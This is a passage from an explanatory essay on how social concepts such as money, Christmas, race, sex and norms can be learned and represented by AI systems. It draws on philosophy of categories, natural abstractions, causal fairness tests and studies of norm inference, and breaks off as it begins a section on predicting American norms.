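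The philosopher James McAllister attributes a second criterion to Dennett, *projectability*, which means that a pattern holds beyond the cases already observed. A pattern can compress data well without meeting this criterion. A record of which side Swedish drivers kept to on the day before the 1967 switch would have compressed very well but given the wrong prediction for the following day. To foresee the change, an observer had to know that drivers kept left because they expected others to, and that everyone had heard the announcement. The concept of a convention therefore helps predict the switch, which the simpler rule "Swedes keep left" does not. Shah raised the same problem in reply to jbkjr, arguing that the intentional stance's past success with an AI system does not by itself explain why it should still fit the system's behaviour in a situation nobody has seen. An observer also needs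 some account of how the system works, and jbkjr agreed.

### Rival patterns and useless ones

Some concepts are exact and real enough but not worth having. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It has as precise a position as the earth's centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. A vague concept such as friendship can be far more useful for prediction than a perfectly sharp one, which weakens the objection that social concepts are fuzzy.

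The same data can contain more than one useful pattern. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on a sequence. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown has found some order in those exceptions and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer. Brown says Jones's pattern is mere appearance, and Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion. Both are getting rich, and which pattern is better depends on how costly errors are and how long the calculations take. Dennett thinks there may sometimes be nothing deeper to settle such a dispute. Two people might each predict a woman's behaviour well for years while attributing different beliefs to her, and might even disagree about whether she is going to kill herself.

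An outside intelligence could therefore have good concepts for human life that are not ours. It might never notice marriage and instead sort people into long-term couples who share a home. That category would predict who buys groceries together, perhaps better than marriage does, since some spouses live apart. But it would be bad at predicting who inherits when one partner dies without a will in a place where only a spouse inherits, because the court would look for a marriage certificate.

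Social facts differ from Dennett's dots in that courts, employers and neighbours act on their own categories, whereas the dots do not respond to how anyone groups them. A forecaster that ignores those categories will fail to predict the actions that result from them.

### Trees, Christmas and adulthood

Writers on AI alignment have made this point by imagining an alien AI that watches Earth without being able to affect it. The alien would benefit from a concept close to our concept of a tree, because after seeing a trunk and leaves it could infer roots and a certain kind of cell wall without looking for them. It would also benefit from a concept of Christmas, because in many places human behaviour changes sharply every 365 days or so. If people had neither concept, there would still be trees, but there would be no Christmas, and the alien's predictions about late December would fail.

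A forecaster who knew only the date of Christmas could not make all the predictions that the concept allows. Many Orthodox Christians celebrate Christmas on 7 January, and in 2023 Ukraine abolished its public holiday on that day and kept the one on 25 December. Knowing only that Ukrainian offices closed on certain dates would have given a forecaster no reason to expect the change. A forecaster might have predicted it by also knowing that both dates were for the same festival and that the country wanted to distance itself from Russian custom.

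Dennett gives a similar, smaller example. A sign in English offering a free lunch will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo. What the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd much better than its colour or lettering does.

The boundary of adulthood is partly arbitrary, because people mature gradually and societies draw the line at different ages. But an alien that wants to predict whether someone can sign a binding contract should ask whether the person's society regards them as an adult, because age alone would give wrong answers about minors whom a court has declared independent. The line began as a rough summary of how people develop, but people now use it to make decisions, so they have a reason to fight over where it goes.

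According to this argument, an observer that only predicts can treat Christmas much as it treats trees, as a pattern in what some part of the world does. Others have objected that the contrast between the two is too neat. Some argue that a concept becomes "socially constructed" in the troublesome sense only when people fight over it, and that trees could become so too if people could reshape them at will and cared enough to do it. Another objection is that every category trades brevity against precision, so "tree", as opposed to "shrub" or "plant", is also a modelling choice. Both objections seem correct, but neither removes the original difference, because people could stop distinguishing trees from shrubs without any plants disappearing.

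### Whether claims about money are true or only useful

A sceptic could grant that the concept of Christmas is useful to the alien and still deny that claims about money are true in the way claims about rocks are. Alignment writers have argued about this.

The sceptic starts from the idea that concepts, like maps, need to match the world only as far as their purpose requires. Rocks existed before anyone had a concept of them, but money, marriages and mortgages did not. Leaves and ice cubes make bad money, but many other things can serve, including ledger entries and algorithms. According to the sceptic, saying that a currency works means that it is useful, not that it corresponds to anything.

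The opponent answers that people cannot change their bank balances by redefining a word. They can change them by withdrawing cash, but they can also break a rock, and that doesn't make the rock any less a matter of fact. The physical constraints also matter more than the sceptic allows. Grain makes better money than root vegetables, and metal makes better money than grain, and these differences have affected history.

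The opponent also questions why it should matter whether something existed beforehand. The fragments of a smashed rock did not exist until someone smashed it, yet we may want an accurate description of them. Next year's weather does not exist yet either. The sceptic replies that, if determinism is true, the future follows from the present state of the world and its laws. But then next year's money supply follows from them too, so the test no longer distinguishes money from the weather.

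The opponent then moves an alien observer closer in stages. At first it watches from space, and its beliefs about money are plainly scientific and can be right or wrong. Next it sits silently on a human's shoulder, which seems to change nothing. Then it begins to answer the human's questions. When a prediction would alter what the human does, the alien explains how the outcome depends on the prediction instead of giving a single result. Finally, the alien becomes a process inside the human's brain that makes predictions for the rest of the brain to act on. The opponent asks at what stage the alien's beliefs about money stopped being factual, if they were factual in space.

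The sceptic replies that the alien would also notice human wishes shaping institutions. When people want same-sex couples to be able to marry, they change the law. It is no objection to the proposed law that such marriages do not exist yet, because the law is meant to create them rather than describe them. The opponent accepts this but points out that, for the alien, this is one more fact about human behaviour.

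The disagreement narrows once the sceptic grants that anthropologists and sociologists can study existing institutions scientifically. The sceptic's remaining point is about proposals, which do not aim to describe anything, so it gives no reason to doubt descriptions. For example, the claim that two men can marry in a country is false the day before a law first allowing it takes effect and true the day after.

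The last stage of the thought experiment is the least secure. If the predictor is inside someone's head, that person's attitudes help sustain the social facts being predicted. This hardly matters for the dollar, because one person's expectations barely affect it. But if one of two friends privately concludes that the friendship is over, that may be enough to end it. The belief can still be true, but the friend is no longer only observing the friendship.

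A common shorthand on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, fails to distinguish these cases. The forum's *Social Reality* defines social reality as what exists "proportional to how much people believe in it". This definition fits a fashion or a reputation quite well, but not a recession or a forged banknote, because almost everyone can be wrong about those.

### Natural abstractions

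Even if social concepts are useful for predicting people, an outside intelligence might have to be taught them. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests that such an intelligence could often find them by itself. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what is relevant for prediction and discards the rest. The hypothesis is that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds would come to use them.

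Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have made the idea more precise with the notion of a *natural latent*. Divide some data into parts. A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

1. Once you know the variable, the parts are nearly independent, so one part tells you almost nothing more about another.
2. You can recover the variable from any one part alone.

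These conditions explain why different minds might agree. Suppose one observer's variable can be read off from either of two parts of the data, and another observer's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent once it is known. The first variable is something the parts have in common, so the second must contain it. Otherwise the parts would still share something the second had not explained. If each observer's variable meets both conditions, each contains the other, and the two observers have the same concept even if they name it differently.

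The driving convention nearly meets both conditions. Let the parts be the 1,000 drivers and the variable be the side on which the country drives. If drivers deviate at random, then once we know the side, learning one driver's position gives us no further information about another's. This independence is only approximate in practice, since a parked lorry may push several cars in a row across the centre line. The second condition also nearly holds. An observer who initially thinks left and right equally likely, and knows that 1 per cent of drivers deviate, will be 99 per cent sure of the country's side after seeing one driver and 99.99 per cent sure after seeing two who agree. Almost any mind that recorded cars' positions and directions should find this variable, though it would not thereby learn that expectations keep drivers on that side.

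Christmas meets the conditions less well. Suppose the parts are a town's events on a single day, such as shops closing, trains not running and families gathering for dinner, and the variable is whether it is Christmas. Knowing that it is Christmas does not make these events independent. A shop may be shut because its staff rely on the trains, and a devout family is more likely both to go to church and to sing carols at home. A single event may not reveal the day either, since shops also close for strikes, and a Muslim family's dinner may be much the same as on any other evening. Christmas easily meets a weaker form of the second condition, which requires only that the variable can be recovered when any one part is missing. It also does better if the parts are whole neighbourhoods, because shuttered shops, empty bus stops and lit windows together are fairly conclusive. So whether Christmas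 counts as natural depends partly on how the observer divides up the data, much as the result for the driving convention depended on what the observer wrote down.

Particular institutional facts seem even harder to detect. Everyone on the road displays the driving convention, but evidence of who owns a certain house may exist only in a land register and a few people's memories. From the street, an owner and a tenant look much alike. If this is right, an outside intelligence would quickly find a society's general conventions but could easily miss who holds which status, unless it learned to read the records.

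### Minds with other goals

Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. Mice presumably have a concept of the vibrations a cat makes when it approaches from behind, and we don't, because no predator hunts us that way. Harwood thinks two systems will share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, the hypothesis that different minds will share concepts comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

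Harwood's clearest example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square it is on. System A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B gets a point for each black square in the central 4 × 4 block and each white square around the rim. If both systems have to use short programs, A will probably develop the concepts of top and bottom, and B those of rim and middle. They see the board in the same way and differ only in their goals. Without the pressure to be brief, a system might have no such concepts and instead store an instruction for every square.

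In the discussion that followed, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that a weak or narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions. The prediction concerns highly capable, general systems. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared, but both became useful concepts for us as our abilities grew. A system could avoid natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computing power or data to perform as well. On this account, persistent disagreement between capable, general-purpose systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis.

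Another reply bears more directly on social facts. If both systems play on the same board, each becomes part of the other's surroundings, and A needs the concepts of rim and middle to predict what B will do. The two systems' goals require the same colour on 18 of the 36 squares and opposite colours on the other 18, so half the squares A sets correctly will keep changing back. A could memorise those squares, but it is shorter to learn that B's goal is a white rim and a black middle.

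An outside intelligence might not care about money or Christmas for their own sake, but they guide what people do, and people are part of the world it would encounter. Harwood anticipated a similar argument with the example of honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. Harwood objects that humans can learn the bees' categories, but it took researchers years of deliberate study, which is hardly natural convergence. That seems right as a criticism of the word "natural", but an intelligence can have a reason to study people without valuing their customs, just as a beekeeper might study the dance only to get more honey.

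The reply also has a limit. A commenter observed that if cultural history ran again, people would probably not invent the metre, though they would still have the concept of distance. Likewise, an outside intelligence might develop the concepts of exchange and mating by itself, but it could learn about the euro or civil partnership only from the people who use them.

*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, a forum post, observes that people mostly predict each other by asking what they would do in the other person's place, perhaps with a trait or two changed. The post warns that this method fails for a superintelligence, which is too unlike us. The method should also fail when an outside intelligence uses it to predict us. A person who has been embarrassed at a formal dinner can guess how another guest feels after using the wrong fork. A mind that has never been embarrassed would need an explicit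 theory of table manners, so it may depend on the concept more than we do.

Agreement among today's language models would be weak evidence that social concepts are natural, because these models learn from text written by people, which already contains words like "money" and "Christmas". A fairer test would give systems with different goals only recordings of human behaviour, without any language, then check whether they distinguish buying from giving.

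## Borderline cases and disputed categories of people

Some transactions would be hard to classify even for a system that could tell buying from giving. At a museum that suggests a donation of twenty dollars, a visitor who hands over five and walks in has done something between the two. Cases like this support the objection that social concepts are too fuzzy to describe facts, but people call a concept fuzzy for at least five reasons, and not all of them count against it.

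1. Some cases are *borderline*. People who know every detail and speak the language perfectly still can't say whether the concept applies, as with the five dollars at the museum.
2. Some things come *in degrees*. Ann may be a closer friend of Ben's than of Carol's.
3. One word may express *two concepts*. "Money", for example, can mean legal tender or whatever shops accept.
4. People may *disagree about what a concept should be*. Campaigners for and against same-sex marriage usually knew what the law was. They disagreed about what it ought to be.
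5. A category may *change over time*. Dutch guilders were legal tender in 2001 but not in 2003.

Borderline cases often arise where something comes in degrees, but not always. Age is a matter of degree, yet where the law sets adulthood at 18, people become adults on an exact date.

### Vagueness in nature

Being a mountain is a matter of degree, and there are borderline cases. Many British hillwalkers count a summit as a mountain if it reaches 2,000 feet. In 2008 surveyors measured Mynydd Graig Goch in Wales, which maps had shown as slightly too low, and found that it exceeded 2,000 feet by about six inches. Its height is a brute fact, but the 2,000-foot threshold is a convention that doesn't correspond to any change in the rock.

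Species also have borderline cases. Biologists often treat two populations as one species if they interbreed. Ensatina salamanders live in a ring around California's Central Valley, and neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round. But where the ends of the ring meet in the south, the two forms rarely interbreed. It is unclear whether the salamanders are one species or two, although human customs had no part in producing them.

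Neither vagueness nor disagreement about definitions is enough to distinguish social facts from natural ones. Astronomers argued over the word "planet" until they voted in 2006 for a definition that excluded Pluto. The vote did not change Pluto's orbit, but when a court or legislature settles a doubtful case, somebody usually gains or loses a right.

### Vehicles and bitcoins

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a *penumbra* of debatable cases, where a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule and has to make a choice. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck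 on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule forbids it.

There may be no fact about whether the park allows roller skates until someone with authority rules on them. If so, a system that confidently answers yes or no is making up a fact. It can still truthfully say that cars are forbidden and that nobody has ruled on skates.

Legislatures can also remove doubts. English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by going to court. In 1885 a judge declared that there was no third kind. A bitcoin seems to be neither, because nobody can hold it and nobody owes it. English judges had been willing to treat bitcoins as property since at least 2019, but the old division meant that this could still be disputed.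 The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act, which became law on 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional kind.

The Act does not list which digital things are property and leaves that to the courts, so some cases remain unsettled. A system would be wrong to state that the Act makes every digital token property.

### Whether old banknotes are money

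Researchers can sometimes find out which kind of fuzziness a concept has. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) describes four online studies of what people call money. In the first, 195 participants read about "post-America", where a virus has destroyed the government and people trade with shells or, in another version, cigarettes. Later the community switches to the other object. Participants saw a picture of each object and rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (total disagreement) to 6.

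Shells and cigarettes averaged 4.48 while people were trading with them and 1.62 while they were not. Old dollar bills, which nobody in post-America accepts, averaged 3.75. Few participants considered the bills half money, even though this average is close to the midpoint of 3.5. About 37 per cent chose 6 and 28 per cent chose 1.

Participants agreed about how post-America worked. Their average answer was 1.57 when asked whether a dollar bill "counts as money in post-America" and 5.12 when asked whether it was created to be money. They split only when asked simply whether the bill *is* money.

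Familiarity with dollars does not explain the result. In the second study, 206 people read about an invented island whose inhabitants traded with X-shaped pieces of iron and then switched to shells. Participants gave the abandoned iron pieces an average rating of 3.68. Across the two studies, roughly 40 per cent of participants judged an object only by its current role and 25 per cent only by the purpose it was made for, while 30 per cent accepted either.

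The word "money" seems to express two concepts, one for whatever plays a certain role in a society and one for objects made to play that role. This seems a more likely explanation of the answers about withdrawn currency than Guala and colleagues' view that it is a kind of borderline case, because people ought to hesitate over a borderline case and most of these participants didn't. A system that averaged the answers would conclude that old notes are somewhat money, which hardly anyone believes. It would do better to say that the notes were made as money and that no shop will take them.

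In the third study, 198 participants rated eight objects that differed in three features that usually go together: whether people had made them to be money, whether people currently traded with them, and whether local norms and the government recognised them as a means of payment. Recognition raised the rating by about 2.0 points, use by 1.2 and original purpose by 1.1. Participants fell into two groups. When people traded with an object but did not recognise it as money, 58 per cent of participants rated it fairly low and 42 per cent rated it high. Searle and his critics who explain money by incentives disagree about much the same case, so evidence of ordinary usage will not settle their dispute.

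People did hesitate over one combination, when an object had been made to be money and people still traded with it, but nobody officially recognised it any longer. Most answers were 4 or 5, so money can be a matter of degree as well. The participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay, and the researchers think people elsewhere, for instance where cards are rare, might answer differently.

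### What a fairness test holds fixed

It is also often unclear which facts are part of a category of people and which are only its consequences. In the early 1970s Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this in a diagram with two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. He identifies discrimination with the direct path. To measure it, an auditor would change an applicant's sex in the model while holding the choice of department fixed.

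Many proposed fairness tests for machine learning work in this way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that these tests rest on a mistake about what sex is as a social category. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A causal test compares what happens when an applicant's sex changes and other features, such as choice of department, stay fixed.
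2. The comparison isolates the effect of sex only if sex and choice of department are separate things, so that changing one leaves the other, and what it means, as it was. This requirement is called *modularity*.
3. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of what sex means in a society, including the roles, expectations and opportunities that go with it.
4. The category that matters for discrimination is therefore partly made up of those social patterns. One of them is that more men than women apply to study mathematics, which people think of as a male subject.
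5. Causal tests treat these same patterns as separate effects of sex.
6. Causal tests therefore try to separate the category from parts of itself, and cannot isolate its effect.

They use Catholicism to explain the difference between a cause and a part. An uncle's influence might cause John to become a Catholic, but belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different, so a researcher could not assume that being Catholic would still have the same effects.

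To support the third step, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind but not like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and employers expected less of them, belonging to that category would come to mean more than having a certain kind of ear.

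The fourth step does not simply follow from the third. We care whether people smoke largely because it causes lung cancer, but lung cancer is an effect of smoking, not part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that smoking would be the same activity if it were harmless, whereas without any sexed roles or expectations there would be only bodily differences and no social category. That is plausible for sex as sociologists study it but less so for the "sex" that a doctor records at birth, so here too one word may express two concepts.

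### In defence of causal tests

The best-known experiments on discrimination do not change anyone's race or sex. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that the experimenters changed a *signal* of race, the applicant's name. Changing the name is a way to study racial discrimination only because employers treat it as information about the applicant's race. The experimenters therefore don't need to establish what a person would have been like if they had been another race all their life, and the experiment can work even if race is socially constructed.

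Greiner and Rubin had earlier proposed that such experiments change the employer's *perception* of race. Weinberger thinks this is nearly right, but that perception cannot replace race in the diagram. Earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, and this employer's perception of the candidate today cannot explain that. Weinberger's own account applies where someone detects a person's race and reacts to it, but less easily where a bank refuses loans to a whole neighbourhood.

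Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a more ambitious defence in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that social facts may be part of what race is, but argue that race can still be a cause. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behaviour distinguishes crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one has only red and blue. An *alignment* translates between the two models by counting crimson and scarlet as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue.

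The simpler model is acceptable if it is *causally consistent* with the detailed one. This means we get the same result whether we change crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translate, or translate first and then change red to blue. If the bird ignored cyan things but pecked at turquoise ones, the effect of changing red to blue would depend on the shade of blue.

A pigeon trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can turn the object blue while keeping it crimson. Mossé and colleagues make the same argument about race. On the view they defend, a person's race is made up of lower-level features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position, so it cannot be changed without changing some of them. This is a problem only if a modeller puts race and its parts in the same diagram as if they were separate causes.

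On this account, a CV experiment relies on the following equation, where "do" means that an experimenter sets a value instead of merely observing it:

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(CV 1)) − P(callback | do(CV 2))

The two CVs differ only in the name. The equation holds if changing the name has the same effect on callbacks as changing race would. This is a substantial assumption because the rest of a CV may also carry racial meaning. An employer may read a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, differently depending on whether the applicant is called Greg or Jamal. If the difference in callbacks between the two names varied greatly from CV to CV, the experiment would have no single effect of race to measure.

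In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that experiments can test for discrimination, but they say researchers must first defend a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires. Mossé and colleagues agree that such judgements are unavoidable and offer their alignments as a way to state them openly. An auditor of the Berkeley figures can truthfully report both a gap of nine percentage points overall and no such gap within departments. Which comparison measures discrimination depends partly on whether the university should be held responsible for how women and men come to choose their departments.

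### Clusters without essences

Some philosophers deny that race exists because they take the word to mean a biological essence, a hidden property that all members of a race share and that explains their other traits. No such property exists. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local populations and only about 6 per cent between the groups usually called races. Geneticists can still infer much about a person's ancestry from many genes together. But everyday racial categories follow ancestry only loosely, and the same person may count as one race in one country and another elsewhere.

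The philosopher Ron Mallon argues in *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016) that a human category can be real without having an essence. Suppose everyone in a society classifies people in a certain way and knows that everyone else does too. Employers and neighbours treat members of the category differently, officials record who belongs to it, and members plan their lives around the treatment they expect. Over time, members come to resemble each other in where they live, what they own and how the police treat them. The practice of classifying people keeps these features clustered together.

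Khalidi's general account of kinds supports the same conclusion. He thinks a category is real, even without an essence, if it has a stable place in a network of causes, so that investigators can use it to explain and predict other things.

Someone can accept this view without accepting Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. In Mallon's mechanism, classifying people *causes* them to share certain features, whereas Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument requires such features to be *part* of the category. A person can therefore regard race as a real social cluster and still draw its effects as separate boxes in a diagram.

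If classification and unequal treatment sustain the cluster, it may weaken when they stop, and people may also change in response to how others classify them. A system that learns from American records how race predicts wealth should not apply the same figures to Brazil, or to the United States fifty years from now. A real cluster also does not justify conclusions about individuals. When a loan applicant's bank statements are available, the average wealth of the applicant's group adds little information about the applicant.

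### Whales, borders and blue eggs

If a category need not have an essence, perhaps people may draw its boundaries wherever they like. Slate Star Codex's *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, defends a version of this view. In its main example, a time traveller tells King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, like a cow, and not a *dag*, like a herring. Solomon answers that *dag* means a finned creature that swims in the sea. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil, the one with ships or the one with hunters on horseback. Alexander concludes that there are facts about whether whales have hair and where they live, but no further fact about whether they are fish. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* agrees that no scientist, except perhaps a linguist, could discover what a fish is.

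Alexander compares categories to national borders. If a United Nations committee drew the border between Israel and Palestine as a perfect circle around some town, that would be very stupid, but the border would not be *false*. Real borders also have odd exceptions. Turkey had a small plot of land inside Syria because the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks was there.

Alexander then applies this to gender. Most people have all the typical features of a man or all those of a woman, but some have a mixture, so the categories need a tiebreaker. Alexander says the transgender movement proposes using how people identify rather than their chromosomes. That proposal is neither true nor false, and Alexander, who had just admitted a suicidal transgender patient to hospital, thinks an odd boundary is worth accepting to save a life.

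Zack M. Davis has replied in several LessWrong posts. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis writes that many people seemed to be getting the philosophy of language wrong for political convenience, especially on transgender issues. Davis thinks a claim such as "trans women are women" must be argued on its empirical merits and cannot be made true by definition.

The fullest reply is Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), which holds that a category boundary only represents a set of predictions. To put numbers on Davis's example, suppose ten blue eggs contain the metal vanadium and ten red cubes do not. If we sort them by colour and shape, we can predict perfectly which contain vanadium. If we move two cubes into the egg category, ten of its twelve members contain vanadium, so the best prediction for each is a 10/12 chance. The average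 squared error over all twenty objects rises from 0 to about 0.08. If we put everything in one category, the error is 0.25.

On this view, our purposes determine what we want to predict, and the data then determine the boundary. Dolphins belong with fish if we want to predict shape and habitat, and with mammals if we want to predict how they breathe and feed their young. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, another of Davis's posts, argues that grouping them with mammals captures more of what we now know about them. National borders are different because they can change without anyone revising a prediction, as when the United States bought Alaska.

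Davis suspects that people who want a category boundary the data do not support usually want someone to make bad predictions. A dealer could tell customers that a few of his silver bars are gold, or he could redefine "gold" to include those bars. Either way, customers who don't know about the new definition would get silver when they expected gold.

A commenter objected that a dealer who announces the new definition deceives nobody, since customers can allow for it. Davis replied by asking whether lying would also stop being deceptive if listeners knew how often the speaker lied. The commenter's objection seems stronger. Customers can use a published definition to work out exactly which silver bars the dealer calls gold, but if they know only that he lies 5 per cent of the time, they can't tell which statements to doubt. This defence works only if the customers actually know the definition.

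Alexander and Davis partly agree. In an edit that Davis dates to December 2019, Alexander warned that people must accept the consequences of their definitions, which can include confusion and deceptive rhetoric, and that usually only a few definitions are plausible, given how the world is. They still disagree about whether purposes other than prediction, such as kindness, can justify a boundary.

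Laws create institutional categories instead of describing them, so critics can call a voting age of 16 unwise but not inaccurate. Davis is right about categories that people rely on for information, such as "contains vanadium". Words like "woman" and "man" serve both purposes. They help a doctor guess who needs cervical screening, and they also appear in laws about who may use certain services. A definition that suits one use may be a bad one for the other, and the meaning people attach to such words in their own lives is a separate matter.

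### What a system should say

Developers have written policies on disputed questions, though these mostly don't address categories specifically. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells models to describe the significant views fairly, with attention to the evidence, and to avoid false balance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to use neutral rather than loaded terms and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but to state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear.

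President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that the US government buys. *Truth-seeking* means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. The order does not regulate models that companies sell to other customers.

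The two principles can be hard to apply to social categories. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. But the gap in callbacks between white-sounding and Black-sounding names is an experimental result, and a truth-seeking model should report it when asked. Whether the gap is an example of systemic racism depends partly on what that term means. A neutral answer would include the different meanings people give the term and which of those meanings the result fits.

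Courts offer a useful model for answering questions about disputed words. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refers to biological sex, and the judges said they were not defining the word for other purposes. In Argentina, a 2012 law lets people change their registered sex by declaration. So if a user asks whether a certain trans woman is legally a woman, the answer depends on the country, the law and the date. Once these are specified, the question often has a definite answer, which the system should give even if the user dislikes that law. If the user asks what the law *should* be, the system can set out the main arguments and the facts each side relies on.

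Sometimes a system should not classify a person at all. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions.

In other cases the system can replace the disputed category with whatever the decision depends on. Many American laboratories used to estimate kidney function from a blood test with an equation that raised the result by about 16 per cent if the patient was Black. The adjustment reflected an average difference in the study data, but it could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they were and delay treatment. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. It also called for wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which gives doctors a better estimate without requiring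 anyone to decide who is Black.

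## What AI systems get right and wrong about norms, roles and authority

An AI system can often work without knowing a patient's race, but it usually needs to know what the people around it expect. An assistant that answers a school's phone, for example, needs some idea of what would sound rude and whether the caller has a right to see a pupil's records. Researchers have tested AI systems on manners far more thoroughly than on authority.

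### Telling a norm from a habit

Suppose a learner enters an unfamiliar restaurant and wants to know whether there is a norm against using phones. Before looking round, it gives the norm a probability of 0.1. It assumes that each diner will leave their phone alone with probability 0.98 if there is a norm and 0.8 if there isn't. It then watches ten diners, none of whom touches a phone.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each diner, the learner multiplies its odds by 0.98/0.8, treating the diners as independent:

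(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.98 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.111 × 7.6 ≈ 0.85

Odds of 0.85 correspond to a probability of about 0.46.

Then a phone rings in somebody's bag, and a stranger at the next table tells the owner off. Suppose a ringing phone would bring a rebuke half the time if there were a norm, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. The rebuke multiplies the odds of a norm by 25, a larger change than the ten quiet diners produced. The odds are now about 21 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

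Sometimes only a rebuke can show that a norm exists. If the restaurant is in a cellar with no signal, diners might leave their phones alone 98 per cent of the time without any norm. Watching ten thousand of them would then not change the odds that there is one, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour and differ only in how people react when somebody breaks the pattern.

A rebuke is weaker evidence of a norm when more people would complain for reasons of their own. If 10 per cent of diners would snap at a ringing phone even without a norm against it, the same rebuke raises the probability of a norm only to about 0.81. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) addresses this by requiring the sanctions behind a norm to follow a general, conventional pattern that does not depend on personal relationships. One person's dislike of ringtones is not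 such a pattern, so a cautious learner would wait for a second stranger to object.

Breaking the pattern is also evidence. If an eleventh diner deliberately makes a call, which has a probability of 0.02 under the norm and 0.2 without it, the learner's probability that the norm exists falls from 0.46 to about 0.08. If someone then rebukes the diner for the call, it rises to 0.68.

People seem to reason roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a restaurant customer who could return a tray or leave it on the table. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely if the customer left the tray, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the customer to return it. A story about littering produced the same pattern.

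Participants also distinguished norms from desires. They expected a norm to make customers more likely to return their trays, even customers who didn't want to. Statistical models that included both norms and desires predicted participants' judgements well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, while a model with norms alone did much worse. The experiment did not show how people think norms and desires interact, because the version that best fitted the answers about littering was the worst of the three at fitting the answers about trays.

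Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, later gave a similar method to artificial agents in a simulated world. Each agent assumed that the others mostly complied with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, and inferred the norms from the compliance and violations it observed. The agents learned rules for managing common resources and for rewarding work that benefited the group. Assuming shared norms makes learning fast, but it could mislead an agent in a population that has habits and no norms.

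### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Language models learn about norms mainly from what people have written. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much they have learned, using 555 scenarios that combine 37 behaviours, such as flirting and blowing one's nose, with 15 situations, such as a bus and a job interview. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

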